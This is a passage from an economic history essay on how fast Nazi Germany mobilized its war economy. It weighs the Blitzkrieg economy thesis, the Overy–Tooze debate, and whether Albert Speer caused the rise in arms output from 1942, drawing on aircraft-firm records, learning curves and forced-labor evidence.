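The severity of the threat could explain much of the effort countries made, whatever their wealth or regime. People work longer hours and accept smaller rations when an invader is approaching, and owners have less reason to hold out for a better price. Harrison found that countries close to the front tried harder, and in the equation above an ocean reduces the shift by about 18 percentage points. But the United States mobilized as vigorously as the others in the Second World War, so distance evidently was not decisive. Defeats also often stiffened resistance, and a losing country had a stronger reason to convert the factories it still held.

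Preparation is harder to assess, partly because it can mean either plans or factories. Harrison finds that war plans had little identifiable influence on what countries eventually supplied to the front, and suggests that the best preparation was to be large and prosperous beforehand. But existing factories are more useful than plans to build them, and between 1928 and 1940 the Soviet Union increased the equipment and buildings of its engineering and metal industries more than eightfold. If those plants account for the speed of Soviet mobilization in 1942, much of that mobilization took place before the war began.

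Supporters of central command could claim that investment for their side, since a dictatorship made it by holding down consumption for a decade. They would then be arguing that a centralized state can prepare for longer, not that it can change course quickly when something unexpected happens. The ability to change course quickly matters more for a forecast about a sudden change in technology.

### What each position predicts

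By one estimate that Harrison cites, German and British factory workers produced almost the same amount per head in 1937. The argument from wealth therefore predicts only a modest difference between the two countries, with Britain ahead because it had fewer unproductive farms. The argument from central command predicts that Germany would convert faster, while the theory that dictatorship slows mobilization predicts that Britain would. For the Soviet Union and the United States, the arguments from wealth and command make opposite predictions.

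Different kinds of delay would also be evidence for different mechanisms. If fear of unrest held a dictator back, the country's military burden should have stayed low. Rivalry, false reports or uncorrected mistakes could instead have left it with few weapons despite a high burden. In the table, "conversion" means the lag between the decision to mobilize and the production of weapons.

| Position | Germany | Soviet Union | Britain | United States |
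|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central command speeds mobilization | Early start and quick conversion, unless divided authority gets in the way | Fastest conversion of the four once Stalin gives the order | Late start, then slow conversion while Parliament, owners and unions bargain | Latest start and slow conversion, for the same reasons as in Britain |
| Dictatorship slows mobilization | Early start, but either a low burden to spare civilians or high spending that yields few weapons | False reports and uncorrected mistakes slow conversion; the burden rises sharply only when defeat threatens the rulers | Late start, then a faster rise in the burden than in Germany and quicker correction of mistakes | Late start, then a rapid rise in the burden and quick conversion |
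| Regime type matters little | Slightly behind Britain, with any larger gap due to choices about weapons | Smallest shift and probable collapse on wealth alone; invasion and prewar factories could reverse this | Large, quick shift once the threat is close | Largest growth in total output, though distance may delay the start |

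## Whether Germany held back its war economy before 1942

All three positions assume that German leaders wanted as many weapons as they could get. If Hitler instead chose to keep arms production low until 1942, Germany's late peak is poor evidence about how fast a dictatorship can convert its industry, because the regime wasn't really trying to do so in the first two years of the war. For years, historians commonly believed that he had made this choice.

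### The Blitzkrieg economy thesis

The idea that Germany deliberately limited its war production early in the war came from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which the American government set up in November 1944 to study the effects of Allied bombing on Germany. The Survey's economists, including John Kenneth Galbraith, reached this conclusion when they tried to explain why Germany had at first made so few weapons compared with Britain. Nicholas Kaldor, another economist on the team, wrote in 1946 that Germany had made "no serious attempt to exploit her war potential fully". Burton Klein, who had also worked for the Survey, argued in a 1959 book that Germans had enjoyed a "prosperous civilian economy" as the war began. Richard Overy recounts this history in a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020).

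The historian Alan Milward turned these findings into a theory in 1965. He argued that Hitler planned a series of short campaigns, which required a stock of the right weapons more than an economy devoted entirely to making them. The regime could therefore switch its factories from one weapon to another as the next enemy required. *A Re-assessment of the German Armaments Production During World War II* (Salavrakos, 2016) summarizes Milward's account as giving priority to the army until July 1940, the air force after the fall of France, and submarines from September to December 1940. Civilians could meanwhile keep most of what they had. Milward thought this changed only in 1942, when the German army was stuck in the Soviet Union.

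Supporters of the thesis had four main pieces of evidence: arms output was flat between 1940 and 1941, factories went on making consumer goods, few additional women took jobs, and most arms plants ran a single shift, so their machines stood idle for much of the day. Even in 1942, according to figures Salavrakos reports, only a tenth of the workers in tank, artillery and small-arms plants and a third of those in aircraft plants worked double shifts.

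Historians also offered political motives for holding back. Mason argued that Hitler feared another home-front collapse like that of 1918, and Nazi ideology favored keeping women at home. If all this is right, Germany's military burden should have been low in 1940 and 1941, and German civilians should have lived noticeably better than British ones.

### The military burden beside Britain's

Germany did not hold back its war economy before 1942, and its war burden was not low. In *Resource mobilization for World War II*, Harrison (1988) measured the burden for both Germany and the Soviet Union as war spending divided by national income, after subtracting the wear and tear on machines and buildings from income. This makes the percentages a little higher than those in the earlier table of German and Soviet burdens. The munitions figures below come from Raymond Goldsmith, an economist at the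 American War Production Board, who valued every country's weapons at 1944 American prices.

| | 1938 | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military burden, Germany | 17% | 25% | 44% | 56% | 69% | 76% |
| Military burden, Britain | 7% | 16% | 48% | 55% | 54% | 57% |
| Munitions output, Germany (billion dollars) | no figure | no figure | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Munitions output, Britain (billion dollars) | no figure | no figure | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 |

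In 1938 Germany's military burden was more than twice Britain's. Britain's was higher in 1940, when invasion threatened, and the two were level in 1941. Since few people would say that Churchill's government was sparing its civilians in 1941, it is hard to say that Hitler's government was doing so.

Germany and Britain both drew on resources from abroad, Germany mainly from the lands it had conquered and Britain from America and its own overseas investments. With net imports subtracted from war spending, the burden in 1941 was 44 percent in Germany and 41 percent in Britain, so plunder does not explain the high German figure.

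Military spending also kept rising through the period when the thesis predicts a lull. Overy puts it at 17 billion marks in 1938/39, 38 billion in 1939/40 and 56 billion in 1940/41. The last year began after Poland had fallen and ended around the time Germany was massing troops to invade the Soviet Union. If the government had been counting on easy victories, it could have eased off after defeating France, but it spent almost half as much again that year as the year before.

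Harrison changed his mind. In a 1988 article, he described Germany's economy as full of untouched reserves. Ten years later he listed that article, along with the books by Klein and Milward, as an example of the belief that Germany stayed relatively unmobilized until late in the war, and wrote that such generalizations "now appear to be inaccurate".

### Civilians, women and new factories

How far German living standards fell is less certain. By Overy's figures, German consumption per head in 1942 was 75 percent of its 1938 level, compared with 87 percent in Britain. Rationing started in 1939. City families ate potatoes and bread with a little meat, and many could rarely buy clothes or shoes.

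Gordon (2008), in *Did Economics Cause World War II?*, cites a series by the historian Avraham Barkai that shows a much smaller fall in consumption per head. With 1936 set at 100, consumption was 108 in 1939 and 100 again in 1942. This drop of only 7 percent after the war began is compatible with Klein's argument.

But a 7 percent drop in consumption is hard to reconcile with the military burden. In 1939 the war took 24 percent of Germany's national income, after subtracting net imports. By 1942 it took 52 percent of an income about 5 percent larger. The amount left for everything else therefore fell by a third, from 76 to about 50 (105 × 0.48), taking 1939 income as 100. Consumption could have fallen by as little as 7 percent only if investment and civil government had absorbed nearly all of the loss.

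But Overy's figure may exaggerate the hardship. Harrison pointed out in 1988 that the armed forces were feeding, clothing and housing a growing share of German men out of the military budget. If a tenth of a country's people join the army, household spending can fall by a tenth without anyone eating less. Living standards probably fell by somewhat less than 25 percent, but the civilian economy was not prosperous.

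The evidence on women's employment supports the thesis better. According to Harrison, Germany's working population grew by about a million between 1939 and 1943, and women made up only a fifth of the increase. In Britain, 2.2 million more women went to work over the same years. German working hours also barely changed between 1939 and 1942.

But women's employment in Germany had started from a much higher level. Women made up about 37 percent of the German workforce in May 1939, while in Britain their share peaked at 33 percent during the war. Germany therefore had fewer women left to recruit. Many of those already working were probably on farms, which still employed 29 percent of German workers in 1933, and moving them into factories would have reduced food production.

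To enlarge its workforce, the regime brought in foreigners by force and put prisoners of war to work. By 1944 there were 7.5 million of these workers in Germany. This is consistent with the idea that Nazi leaders preferred not to conscript German women, but not with the idea that they were content with a small labor force.

Investment is the strongest evidence against the thesis that Germany held back its war economy. A government that expected only short wars would have bought weapons first and built factories later, since a factory that takes two years to build is no use in a campaign planned for next spring. Germany did nearly the opposite, as the Four-Year Plan's large share of prewar investment already suggests. Scherner (2010), in *Nazi Germany's preparation for war*, used previously neglected sources to reconstruct the investment figures and found a "spectacular investment boom" from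 1936/37, aimed mainly at expanding the industrial base for war. Purchases of finished arms, by contrast, stagnated between 1937 and 1939.

Construction of arms plants continued after the war started. According to Overy's figures, reported by Salavrakos, investment in the arms industry was 1.3 billion marks in the last four months of 1939, 5.8 billion in 1940 and 7.6 billion in 1941. The tank maker Henschel added 100,000 square meters to its works at Kassel, and new tank plants went up at Sankt Valentin in Austria and at Plauen.

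High investment does not necessarily mean good planning. In 1988 Harrison blamed some of the investment on the private interests of firms that made machinery and other capital goods, which kept getting orders while the army faced shortages. Whatever the reason for the investment, the steel and labor that went into new factories in 1940 were not available for tanks.

### Rising spending and flat output

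Overy accepts that Germany made surprisingly few weapons, but he rejects the Survey's explanation. He argues that the regime moved labor, materials and money into war production on a very large scale, but output did not rise to match. Hitler wanted far more weapons and less consumption, and the results kept frustrating him.

Overy's main evidence is output per worker in munitions. In Salavrakos, the index falls from 100 in 1939 to 88 in 1940 and 76 in 1941, then recovers to 100 in 1942. Output per worker also fell by nearly a quarter in the aircraft industry, where the workforce grew by half while output rose by 15 percent (1.15 ÷ 1.5 = 0.77).

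Overy blames the armed forces and the way the regime ran the war economy. Officers wanted weapons of the highest quality and kept asking factories to modify them as reports came in from the front. Each change could interrupt production while workers reset machines and waited for new parts. The army preferred to order tanks from specialist firms that built them to exacting specifications. A Junkers 88 bomber needed 4,000 different types of screws and bearings, and in 1939 there were 151 types of truck.

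If Overy is right, Hitler had the power to demand more weapons but lacked the means to get them. That would be a problem for the theory of central command, which treats the power to overrule objections as a government's main need. Officers who asked for one more modification were using the authority the regime had given them, not withholding consent.

One simpler reason for the gap between spending and output is that Germany spent much of the money on soldiers. Its armed forces grew from 4.5 million in 1939 to 7.3 million in 1941, when Britain had 3.4 million. Harrison calculates that for every mark of military pay, Germany spent 1.9 marks on munitions in 1939 but only 0.8 in 1941. Britain still spent 3.4 pounds on munitions for every pound of pay.

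Germany's military spending rose by 47 percent between 1939/40 and 1940/41. If pay and munitions together took a steady share of the total, spending on munitions rose by only about 30 percent. The calculation is rough because it mixes fiscal and calendar years, but it suggests that paying a larger army accounts for perhaps a third of the apparent waste.

Ammunition accounts for some of the rest. After the fall of France, the German army had more shells than it needed, and the regime shifted resources to other weapons. Salavrakos reports that ammunition output fell from 865,000 tons in 1940 to 540,000 in 1941, and that its share of all arms production fell from 36 percent in July 1940 to 20 percent in the summer of 1941. If ammunition was about a third of arms production in 1940, that fall in output would cancel out a rise of nearly a fifth in all other arms production.

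Seemingly flat arms output in 1941 could include a fair amount of growth in some weapons. Germany built about 70 percent more tanks than in 1940 and about a quarter more combat aircraft, though from a low base. Ristuccia and Tooze, in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, criticize the standard international tables of weapons for leaving out ammunition, which made up a large share of total arms output. Such tables can make German production look too small in 1940 and its growth look too fast in 1941.

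The decision to cut ammunition production looks a little like what Milward described, but the regime used the savings for other weapons instead of returning them to civilians. It also misjudged how many shells a war against the Soviet Union would consume, a mistake a democratic government could have made too.

### Whether any slack was left

Overy's account implies that Germany could have made many more weapons in 1940 and 1941 with the resources it had. Tooze goes further than Overy in rejecting the Blitzkrieg thesis. He argues that Germany had no large reserve left to mobilize, so it could not have made many more weapons.

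Tooze, in *Chartbook Newsletter 25*, denies that the regime ever had a strategy that joined its economic, military and diplomatic plans in the way Milward suggested. *Hitler's American dream* (Times Higher Education, 2006), Richard Bessel's review of Tooze's 2006 book, explains that Hitler wanted a short war because he feared that richer enemies would win a long one. The lightning campaign against the Soviet Union was meant to capture oil and grain for a later war with Britain and the United States, and had little to do with sparing German civilians.

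According to Tooze, shortages held back production more than bad management did. Gordon describes how one shortage led to another in occupied France. German troops confiscated food and farmers had little fuel, so the French harvest fell by half between 1938 and 1941. Hungry miners then dug less coal, which worsened Germany's steel shortage. Germany could not make up for its shortages with imports because the British navy controlled the sea. In 1942 Britain imported more than five times as much oil from the United States as Germany did from Romania.

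Overy replies that Germany had more steel, coal, aluminum, machine tools and workers than Britain, yet Britain made more of almost every major class of weapon between 1939 and 1942. The comparison is strong for aircraft. Britain built 13,200 combat aircraft in 1941 and Germany 8,400, although Britain's economy was about five sixths as large. But Germany built more tanks in 1940 and vastly more rifles, and by Goldsmith's valuation its total munitions output was well ahead of Britain's in 1940 and only slightly behind in 1941. Overy's list of resources also leaves out that Britain had a much smaller army to pay and could buy oil and food from overseas.

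The evidence on machine tools seems to support Overy. The Bombing Survey estimated that Germany had more machine tools per worker than the United States by the end of the war. It thought that firms had hoarded general-purpose machines as a hedge against inflation and that many were unproductive. Ristuccia and Tooze compared the two countries' surveys of machine tools, which covered more than a hundred types, and found that German and American factories used similar machines in different proportions. The German stock was therefore not as backward as the Bombing Survey supposed.

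Modern machines may have stood idle at night because Germany had bought too many for its workforce, not because it was holding back. A second shift needs a second set of workers, and Germany had very few to spare after the army had taken so many young men. With so few skilled workers, factories would have run single shifts however hard the government pressed them.

Tooze and the aviation historian Lutz Budrass also dispute the fall in productivity. According to Overy, they argue that output per worker in the arms industry rose steadily from 1939 because workers and managers learned from experience. Ristuccia and Tooze find that output per worker in German metalworking rose by about half between 1939 and 1944, even though many of the workers by 1944 were starving forced laborers. But they have no German productivity figures for the years between, so their data would not show a dip in 1941.

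Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, give revised figures for the years between. They find continuous expansion during the war except in 1941, when both domestic arms production and output per worker fell. Because they argue against the idea that German industry was badly run before Speer, their agreement that there was a slump makes it likely that it happened. They disagree with Overy about 1940, when his index had already dropped by 12 percent.

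Scherner and Streb suggest that the slump was a short-term effect of outsourcing and of giving workers more machinery. If an aircraft firm hands wing production to a furniture company, for example, the furniture workers might spoil materials for several months while the firm's best mechanics spend their days teaching them, so both workforces produce less. Output per worker rises above its old level once the new supplier has learned the job. New machines can have the same effect, because workers must install them and learn to use them before producing anything with them.

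On this account, output was weak in 1941 because Germany was investing in capacity that raised output later. Overy could accept much of this. He notes that heavy investment in the late 1930s and early in the war is compatible with waste, and that only the claim of steady productivity gains contradicts him. New factories might explain a temporary fall in output per worker, but not the air force's repeated design changes.

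Tooze's claim is probably too strong as well. If Germany had been fully mobilized in 1941, its military burden could hardly have risen from 56 to 76 percent in the next two years. Net imports paid for only part of that increase, and the share Germany financed from its own resources rose from 44 to 60 percent. Tooze could fairly answer that the limit rose as new plants opened and forced laborers arrived, but then the limit in 1941 depended partly on earlier choices. Harrison's compromise seems the best. He writes that any slack was "tied up in wasteful intermediate uses within military industry", not in household consumption.

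### What was late

The German war economy was nonetheless late in several respects, including planning for ordinary factories. Most of them still had no mobilization plans in August 1939. Hitler had decided early to build up steel, fuel and rubber, but nobody had decided in similar detail what a sewing machine maker should produce once war broke out, or where it would get the tools.

Germany's arms output in 1941 was about the same as in 1940, even though it attacked the Soviet Union in June and declared war on the United States in December. By Goldsmith's figures, Germany entered the war with a large lead over Britain in munitions and lost that lead within two years.

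Some civilian reserves also remained until 1943. In January 1943, with a German army surrounded at Stalingrad, Hitler ordered men and women outside war work to register for it. In February his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, called for total war, and officials closed shops and small businesses to free their workers. These measures would have been pointless if no reserve had remained, but the war was already absorbing around 70 percent of national income, so the reserve cannot have been very large. The regime also continued to protect German workers from the strictest controls. According to Harrison, the Reich Labour Office resisted a general obligation of national service until the Allies landed in France.

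Germany did well on two of the three meanings of speed. It decided quickly, at least on rearmament, and it moved a large share of its economy to war. That share rose by 39 percentage points between 1938 and 1941. Britain's rose by 48, but from a much lower start, and the two countries finished level. Germany failed on the third meaning, the time between ordering a weapon and finishing it.

This result is strong evidence against the idea that fear of unrest slowed German mobilization, since that fear should have kept the burden low. It only partly fits the argument that dictatorships waste what they mobilize. Frequent design changes and poor coordination may well have come from the way Hitler's government worked, but a huge army, a surplus of shells and many half-finished factories would have held back weapons output for a while under almost any government.

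## What raised German arms output after February 1942

By the official count, German industry made more than three times as many arms in July 1944 as at the start of 1942. Albert Speer, the new armaments minister, got most of the credit. Kaldor, of the Bombing Survey, wrote in 1946 that Speer's administration was the "single great success" of the German war economy. If he was right, Germany had struggled to turn money into weapons because of bad organization, and one minister with enough authority fixed the problem within months, as defenders of central command would expect.

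Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, argue that Speer's reputation rests largely on government documents, economy-wide statistics and his own memoirs. They examined the accounts of individual aircraft firms instead and found that much of what historians credit to Speer had happened at those firms years before he took office.

### Todt's committees and Speer's additions

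Speer's predecessor, Fritz Todt, had already started to hand control of arms production to industry. He set up committees of engineers and managers, each responsible for a class of weapon, and in December 1941 he got Hitler to sign an order for simpler weapons and mass production. Speer extended the committees and added "rings", which did the same job for parts used in many different weapons, such as ball bearings. The committees made firms share their methods, so that a slow maker of tank gearboxes could copy a fast one. They could also give each plant fewer products to make.

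Speer's ministry tried to lengthen production runs by cutting the number of weapon types. A factory that makes one truck model all year loses no time resetting its machines for another. The ministry also limited small design changes and, over the objections of the armed forces, dropped polishing and lacquering that took hours and did not make a weapon more destructive.

Allocating materials was a separate problem, because factories could plan their work only if the steel they had been promised existed. The armed forces had given so many orders the top urgency grade that it no longer helped steelworks decide what to roll first. In April 1942 Speer joined Erhard Milch of the Air Ministry and Paul Körner, Göring's deputy, in a Central Planning Board that divided up steel and other scarce materials.

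In May 1942 the government also ordered a general switch from cost-plus to fixed-price contracts. Under a cost-plus contract, the state pays a firm's costs and adds a percentage as profit. If a gun costs 1,000 marks to make and the contract adds 5 percent, the firm earns 50 marks. If the firm learns to make the gun for 800 marks, its profit falls to 40. With a price fixed in advance at 1,050 marks, the same improvement raises its profit from 50 to 250.

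Speer did not control all arms production, however. He began with the army's weapons and took over naval shipbuilding in 1943, but the Air Ministry kept aircraft, about 40 percent of German arms production, until early 1944. Aircraft output still followed much the same path as the total, so Speer's direct control can't have been necessary for the rise. The comparison is imperfect, because aircraft procurement also got a new chief at almost the same time, Milch in November 1941, and he worked within limits that Speer set.

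### The index and its starting point

Speer's ministry measured its success with an index of arms production that set the average of January and February 1942 at 100. Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* puts the index at 230 in February 1944 and at a record 330 that July. According to Budraß and colleagues, the ministry chose those two months as the baseline because output had been low.

A low starting point exaggerates a rise, and can also make a return to trend look like a turning point. Suppose a country's arms output grows by 35 percent a year, except that it stalls in 1941 and returns to its old path in 1942. Starting from 100 in 1940, output would be 100 again in 1941, 182 in 1942, 246 in 1943 and 332 in 1944. A minister who arrived at the end of 1941 could claim an 82 percent rise in his first year and a 232 percent rise in three. Without the stall, output would have been 135 in 1941,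 and the same 1944 output would be a rise of 146 percent, with no jump in 1942.

Harrison's interpretation is roughly that Speer's reforms returned German output, after the stagnation of 1941, to the gently rising trend of late 1939 to late 1940. On a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, he sees little change of pace in 1942. The weakness of 1941 as a whole therefore exaggerates Speer's gains more than two bad winter months do. German output in the summer of 1944 was also about three times that of the summer of 1941, so measuring from that summer would have made Speer's record look nearly as good.

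The ministry's statisticians also counted arms made in occupied countries. In occupied Poland, production for the German forces nearly quadrupled between February 1942 and May 1944. Including these countries need not distort the total much. If they supplied 10 of every 100 units in early 1942 and then quadrupled their output, production inside Germany still rose from 90 to 290 units, or 3.2 times, compared with 3.3 times for the total. The effect may have been larger in Speer's first year. Figures in *Die deutsche Wirtschaft im Zweiten Weltkrieg (1939–1945)* (Pfister 2022) imply that German imports of finished goods, most of them arms, grew by about 40 percent between 1941 and 1942 but by only 3 percent the year after.

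The statisticians also counted repaired aircraft, although repairing a damaged bomber takes far less work than building one. Outright falsification came later. Tooze told Laurence Rees in an interview that when Speer announced a record for tanks before the autumn of 1944, factories had actually made that many, but that the ministry then began adding extra weeks to the last months of the year so that its output curves would keep rising.

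Scherner and Streb, who had questioned the Speer story a decade earlier in *Das Ende eines Mythos?* (2006), revised the series for output and output per worker and separated production inside Germany from production in occupied countries. They find no structural break in 1942, meaning no lasting shift to faster growth. Only 1941 departs from the trend, because of that year's slump. They conclude that Speer and his statisticians invented the armaments miracle.

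That conclusion is fair about the sudden break but not about the rise. Tank output grew nearly fivefold between 1941 and 1944, which is too large an increase for the choice of base year to explain. The revised series doesn't show why the slump ended. If outsourcing and new machinery caused the slump, as Scherner and Streb suggest, output would have recovered under any minister. If the cause was bad management, as Overy thinks, Speer may well have ended it. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence of what was happening inside the factories.

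### Learning to build the Ju 88

Budraß and colleagues used annual audits of six aircraft firms and the company files of a seventh. Together the seven made up about half the industry. A state-owned accounting company had recorded their prices, costs and workforces, and sometimes every machine they bought.

Most of these firms worked on the Junkers 88, a twin-engine bomber. In 1938 Göring put Junkers in charge of a program to mass-produce it. Junkers directed what the other firms produced, organized their supplies of material and labor, and shared its designs and methods with them. Speer may have modeled his committees partly on this arrangement. The Air Ministry also introduced fixed-price contracts for aircraft in spring 1937, five years before the general order.

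German planners expected a long production run to save labor, because they knew about the learning curve, the regular fall in labor or cost per unit as a factory's cumulative output grows. One common form of it is

L(n) = L(1) × n^(log₂ r)

where L(n) is the labor needed for the nth aircraft and r is the fraction that remains after each doubling of cumulative output. If each doubling cuts labor by 20 percent, r is 0.8. Suppose the 100th aircraft takes 40,000 hours. The 200th takes 32,000, the 400th 25,600, the 800th 20,480 and the 1,600th 16,384. After four doublings, 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of the original labor remains.

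The savings come quickly at first. At 100 aircraft a month, the factory in this example needs one month for the first doubling of cumulative output and eight for the fourth. A program that begins in 1939 will therefore make its largest gains in labor within a year or two, long before it delivers most of its aircraft.

The Ju 88 followed this pattern. Three of the firms needed an average of 100,000 working hours per aircraft in October 1939 and 15,317 in August 1941. If hours per aircraft fall by 20 percent each time cumulative output doubles, a fall that large takes between eight and nine doublings, roughly from the 10th aircraft to the 3,400th. Across the seven firms, value added per worker rose by 17.3 percent in both 1938 and 1939, by 9.2 percent in 1940 and by 6 percent in 1941. Under Speer it rose by only 3.5 percent in 1942 and 3.7 percent in 1943.

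Those last two figures are probably too low. Value added is measured in money, and the Air Ministry kept cutting the price it paid for each aircraft. Junkers' total cost per Ju 88 fell by a third between the business years 1940/41 and 1942/43. If the price also falls by a third, a worker has to produce 50 percent more aircraft to keep value added the same. By the end of that period Junkers needed only about 7,000 hours per aircraft, so at least by this measure, large savings continued well into Speer's time.

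Hours per aircraft, by contrast, overstate the gain, because a firm can reduce them by buying parts it used to make. By Pfister's figures, bought-in parts rose from 56 percent of Junkers' production costs in 1939 to 88 percent in 1943, so some of the missing hours had moved to other companies. *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2009) counts this outsourcing, along with learning, as a real source of efficiency, since a supplier that makes only wings can become very good at making them. The true gain after 1941 must lie between the two measures.

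It is also unclear whether workers or managers learned more. New recruits made up about 40 percent of Junkers' staff each year, and many left within months, so Budraß and colleagues think managers learned more, by introducing assembly lines, using interchangeable parts and collecting suggestions from the shop floor. At the firm Siebel, final assembly of a Ju 88 took an average of 9 workers in 1941 and 2.2 in 1943. In aircraft, at least, long production runs and the contracts that encouraged them came before these changes, which Speer's admirers would call rationalization and credit to him.

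Even fixed prices worked imperfectly. Officials set a price for six batches of Ju 88s at a time, and Junkers' profits generally rose until the next price cut. Budraß and colleagues suspect that the company sometimes delayed improvements until a new price took effect.

The government could redirect factories at will, and doing so too often could also destroy the expertise they had built up. Heinkel's plant at Oranienburg switched from whole bombers to Ju 88 wings in 1940, to a new heavy bomber in 1942 and to fighters in 1944. It had the highest output per worker of the seven in 1940 and then lost ground. Henschel spent part of 1943 preparing to build a heavy fighter before the Air Ministry canceled the order and sent it back to the Ju 88.

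### The machines and the people who ran them

Germany had also been adding factories and machines for years. In the seven aircraft firms, plant and equipment grew by an average of 18 percent a year before 1941, 16 percent in 1941 and 8 percent afterward. These estimates correct the official accounts, in which firms wrote off new machines early under special tax allowances and omitted rented plants.

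Ristuccia and Tooze estimate that German metalworking as a whole had about 990,000 machine tools in 1938 and 1.57 million in January 1945. They point out that Germany could have had another artillery piece for every tool it installed, but that the tools bought before 1942 made it possible to produce more guns later.

One can estimate roughly how much more machinery and labor contributed. Ristuccia and Tooze use a standard formula that gives the growth of machinery a weight of 0.3 and that of labor 0.7, and treats whatever growth remains as better use of both. Between 1939 and 1944, their index of metalworking output rose from 160 to 325 and employment from 164 to 222. In logarithms, using the tool counts above,

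0.71 = (0.3 × 0.46) + (0.7 × 0.30) + 0.36

Machines account for about a fifth of the growth in output and workers for three tenths. The other half came from better use of both, which could reflect learning, longer production runs and better management, including Speer's reforms. This estimate covers civilian metal goods as well as weapons, and it does not show whether the improvement came before or after 1942.

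Rolf Wagenführ, the ministry's chief statistician, estimated that the arms workforce inside Germany grew by 30 percent between the start of 1942 and the summer of 1944, while output tripled. Harrison reports that the number of foreign workers and prisoners of war in war production rose from half a million in 1941 to 3.5 million in 1944, when they made up a third of the munitions workforce. That puts the workforce at about 10.5 million in 1944, and at about 8.1 million earlier if it grew by 30 percent. The number of Germans in it would then have fallen from about 7.6 million to 7 million, which means that foreigners supplied the whole increase and also replaced Germans sent to the front.

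Most of these workers were forced to work. From 1942 Fritz Sauckel, Hitler's commissioner for labor, rounded up workers across occupied Europe, sometimes by conscripting everyone born in a given year. Pfister puts the wartime total at about 13.5 million foreign civilians, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates. Soviet civilians in the Ruhr mines cost their employers a little over half as much per day as Germans. An Air Ministry document rated most groups of foreign workers at between 50 and 95 percent of German productivity, and Soviet women and skilled Czechs at 90 to 100 percent. Camp inmates could typically expect to live only a few months.

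At Heinkel's Oranienburg plant, the share of manual workers who came from the nearby concentration camp rose from 11 percent in September 1942 to 53 percent by March 1944. Heinkel was exceptional; Junkers relied mainly on foreign civilians.

Forced labor is evidence that a dictatorship can move workers on a scale few elected governments would attempt. But most of these workers came from conquered countries, so the evidence is as much about what an empire can take from its subjects as about how a state mobilizes its own people. The regime had less success ordering Germans out of their usual trades. The firm ATG told its auditors that such workers needed long training, and Arado dismissed 1,100 workers as unsuitable in 1942. Budraß and colleagues suspect that some of them were pretending to be incompetent so they could go home.

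### The Fighter Staff of 1944

The last part of the rise came after German arms output had made no sustained progress between July 1943 and February 1944, according to *The Wages of Destruction*. Then, as American escort fighters were destroying the German air force, the Air Ministry agreed to share control of aircraft production with Speer. A new Fighter Staff had first claim on resources and could take any measure it thought necessary. Speer headed it in name, but he was ill until May, so Milch ran it with Karl Otto Saur, one of Speer's officials.

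Monthly aircraft output rose from 1,323 in February to 3,538 by September, and most of these aircraft were fighters. Measured by weight, output doubled between February and July. Over those five months the arms index rose from 230 to 330. The Fighter Staff accounted for two thirds of that increase, or about 67 of the 230 points the index gained in the whole period after early 1942.

This case is an unusually direct test of the argument for central command. A single body received authority over a whole industry, and output rose sharply. The methods were brutal. Milch and Saur toured the factories in a special train and punished managers on the spot. At Regensburg they court-martialed two German contractors who had asked for decent housing for their workers. The normal working week became 72 hours, and favored employees received extra food and cigarettes. Milch said he would hang prisoners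 of war in their own factories if they refused to work.

The SS supplied tens of thousands of camp inmates as workers. At Messerschmitt's Regensburg works, camps produced an estimated 35 percent of the output credited to the plant by the summer. The Flossenbürg camp and its branches, which supplied some of that output, killed at least 20,000 people. The Fighter Staff also sought workers among the Hungarian Jews whom the SS was deporting to Auschwitz. In May an official complained to the Staff that the first transports had brought mainly children, women and old men. The SS murdered most of those it judged unfit for work.

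It is unclear how much of the increase the Fighter Staff caused. Even a simple fighter took six months to build from raw material, so measures taken in February could not have their full effect until August. Much of the output through July must have resulted from earlier decisions. In 1943 the Air Ministry had obtained 560,000 additional workers and begun to expand engine production. February was probably another low starting point, since American bombers attacked the main aircraft factories for six days that month.

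In the autumn of 1943 Milch's ministry proposed building 5,390 aircraft a month by July 1944, two thirds of them fighters. Saur called the targets unachievable, but he adopted an almost identical program once Speer's ministry shared control. Germany may have lost several months to a quarrel between two ministries, as the theory that dictatorship breeds rivalry would predict. The regime then removed this obstacle, which it had created itself, by giving one body authority over both sides.

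The Fighter Staff also took resources from other arms programs. Speer told journalists in June 1944 that aircraft production had recovered so quickly because he had moved capacity into it from the tank industry. Tanks had received the same priority from the summer of 1942 to the spring of 1943. A minister who shifts steel and workers to one weapon after another can announce a series of production records while total arms output grows much more slowly than output of the favored weapon.

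### What Speer can still take credit for

The best argument that Speer raised output concerns the 60 percent of arms production outside aircraft. The army's suppliers had mostly worked on cost-plus contracts before 1942, had no equivalent of the Ju 88 program, and came under his ministry from the start. German gun production more than tripled between 1941 and 1943, before the Fighter Staff existed. Budraß and colleagues acknowledge that aircraft may have been unusual, and that historians would need similar factory records for other weapons to find out. The revised totals make a large break from earlier trends in those industries less likely, but they could hide a real improvement in one of them, such as tank production.

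In Broadberry and Harrison's collection, Overy argues more generally that mismanagement had cancelled out what firms were learning, and that Germany reached mass production in 1944, even under Allied bombing, by using its resources better. Learning may make a workforce capable of building more tanks, but it still needs the right steel and a stable design. The continued fall in labor per Ju 88 is compatible with this argument, as is the half of metalworking growth that extra machines and workers cannot explain.

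Speer's reforms probably helped, above all in army weapons, but on the evidence so far they were not the main cause of the rise in output. The plants, the labor and most of the experience would have produced a large increase under any competent minister. The reforms were also not unique to dictatorships. Streb and Vonyó (2014), in *Historical Economics of Wars in the 20th Century*, find that the Allied democracies raised arms output by much the same means and faced the same choice between fixed-price and cost-plus contracts.

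The timing of investment matters most for the theory of central command. The machine tools and aircraft plants that produced the output of 1943 came largely from decisions made between 1936 and 1941. If that investment drove the rise, the change of command in 1942 produced no sudden gain, and Germany took several years to turn decisions into weapons. Concentrated authority did move resources quickly into tanks in 1942 and into fighters in 1944, but both times it relied on existing factories, and in 1944 it also relied on workers whom another ministry had already found.

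## How the Soviet Union moved its factories east in 1941 and 1942

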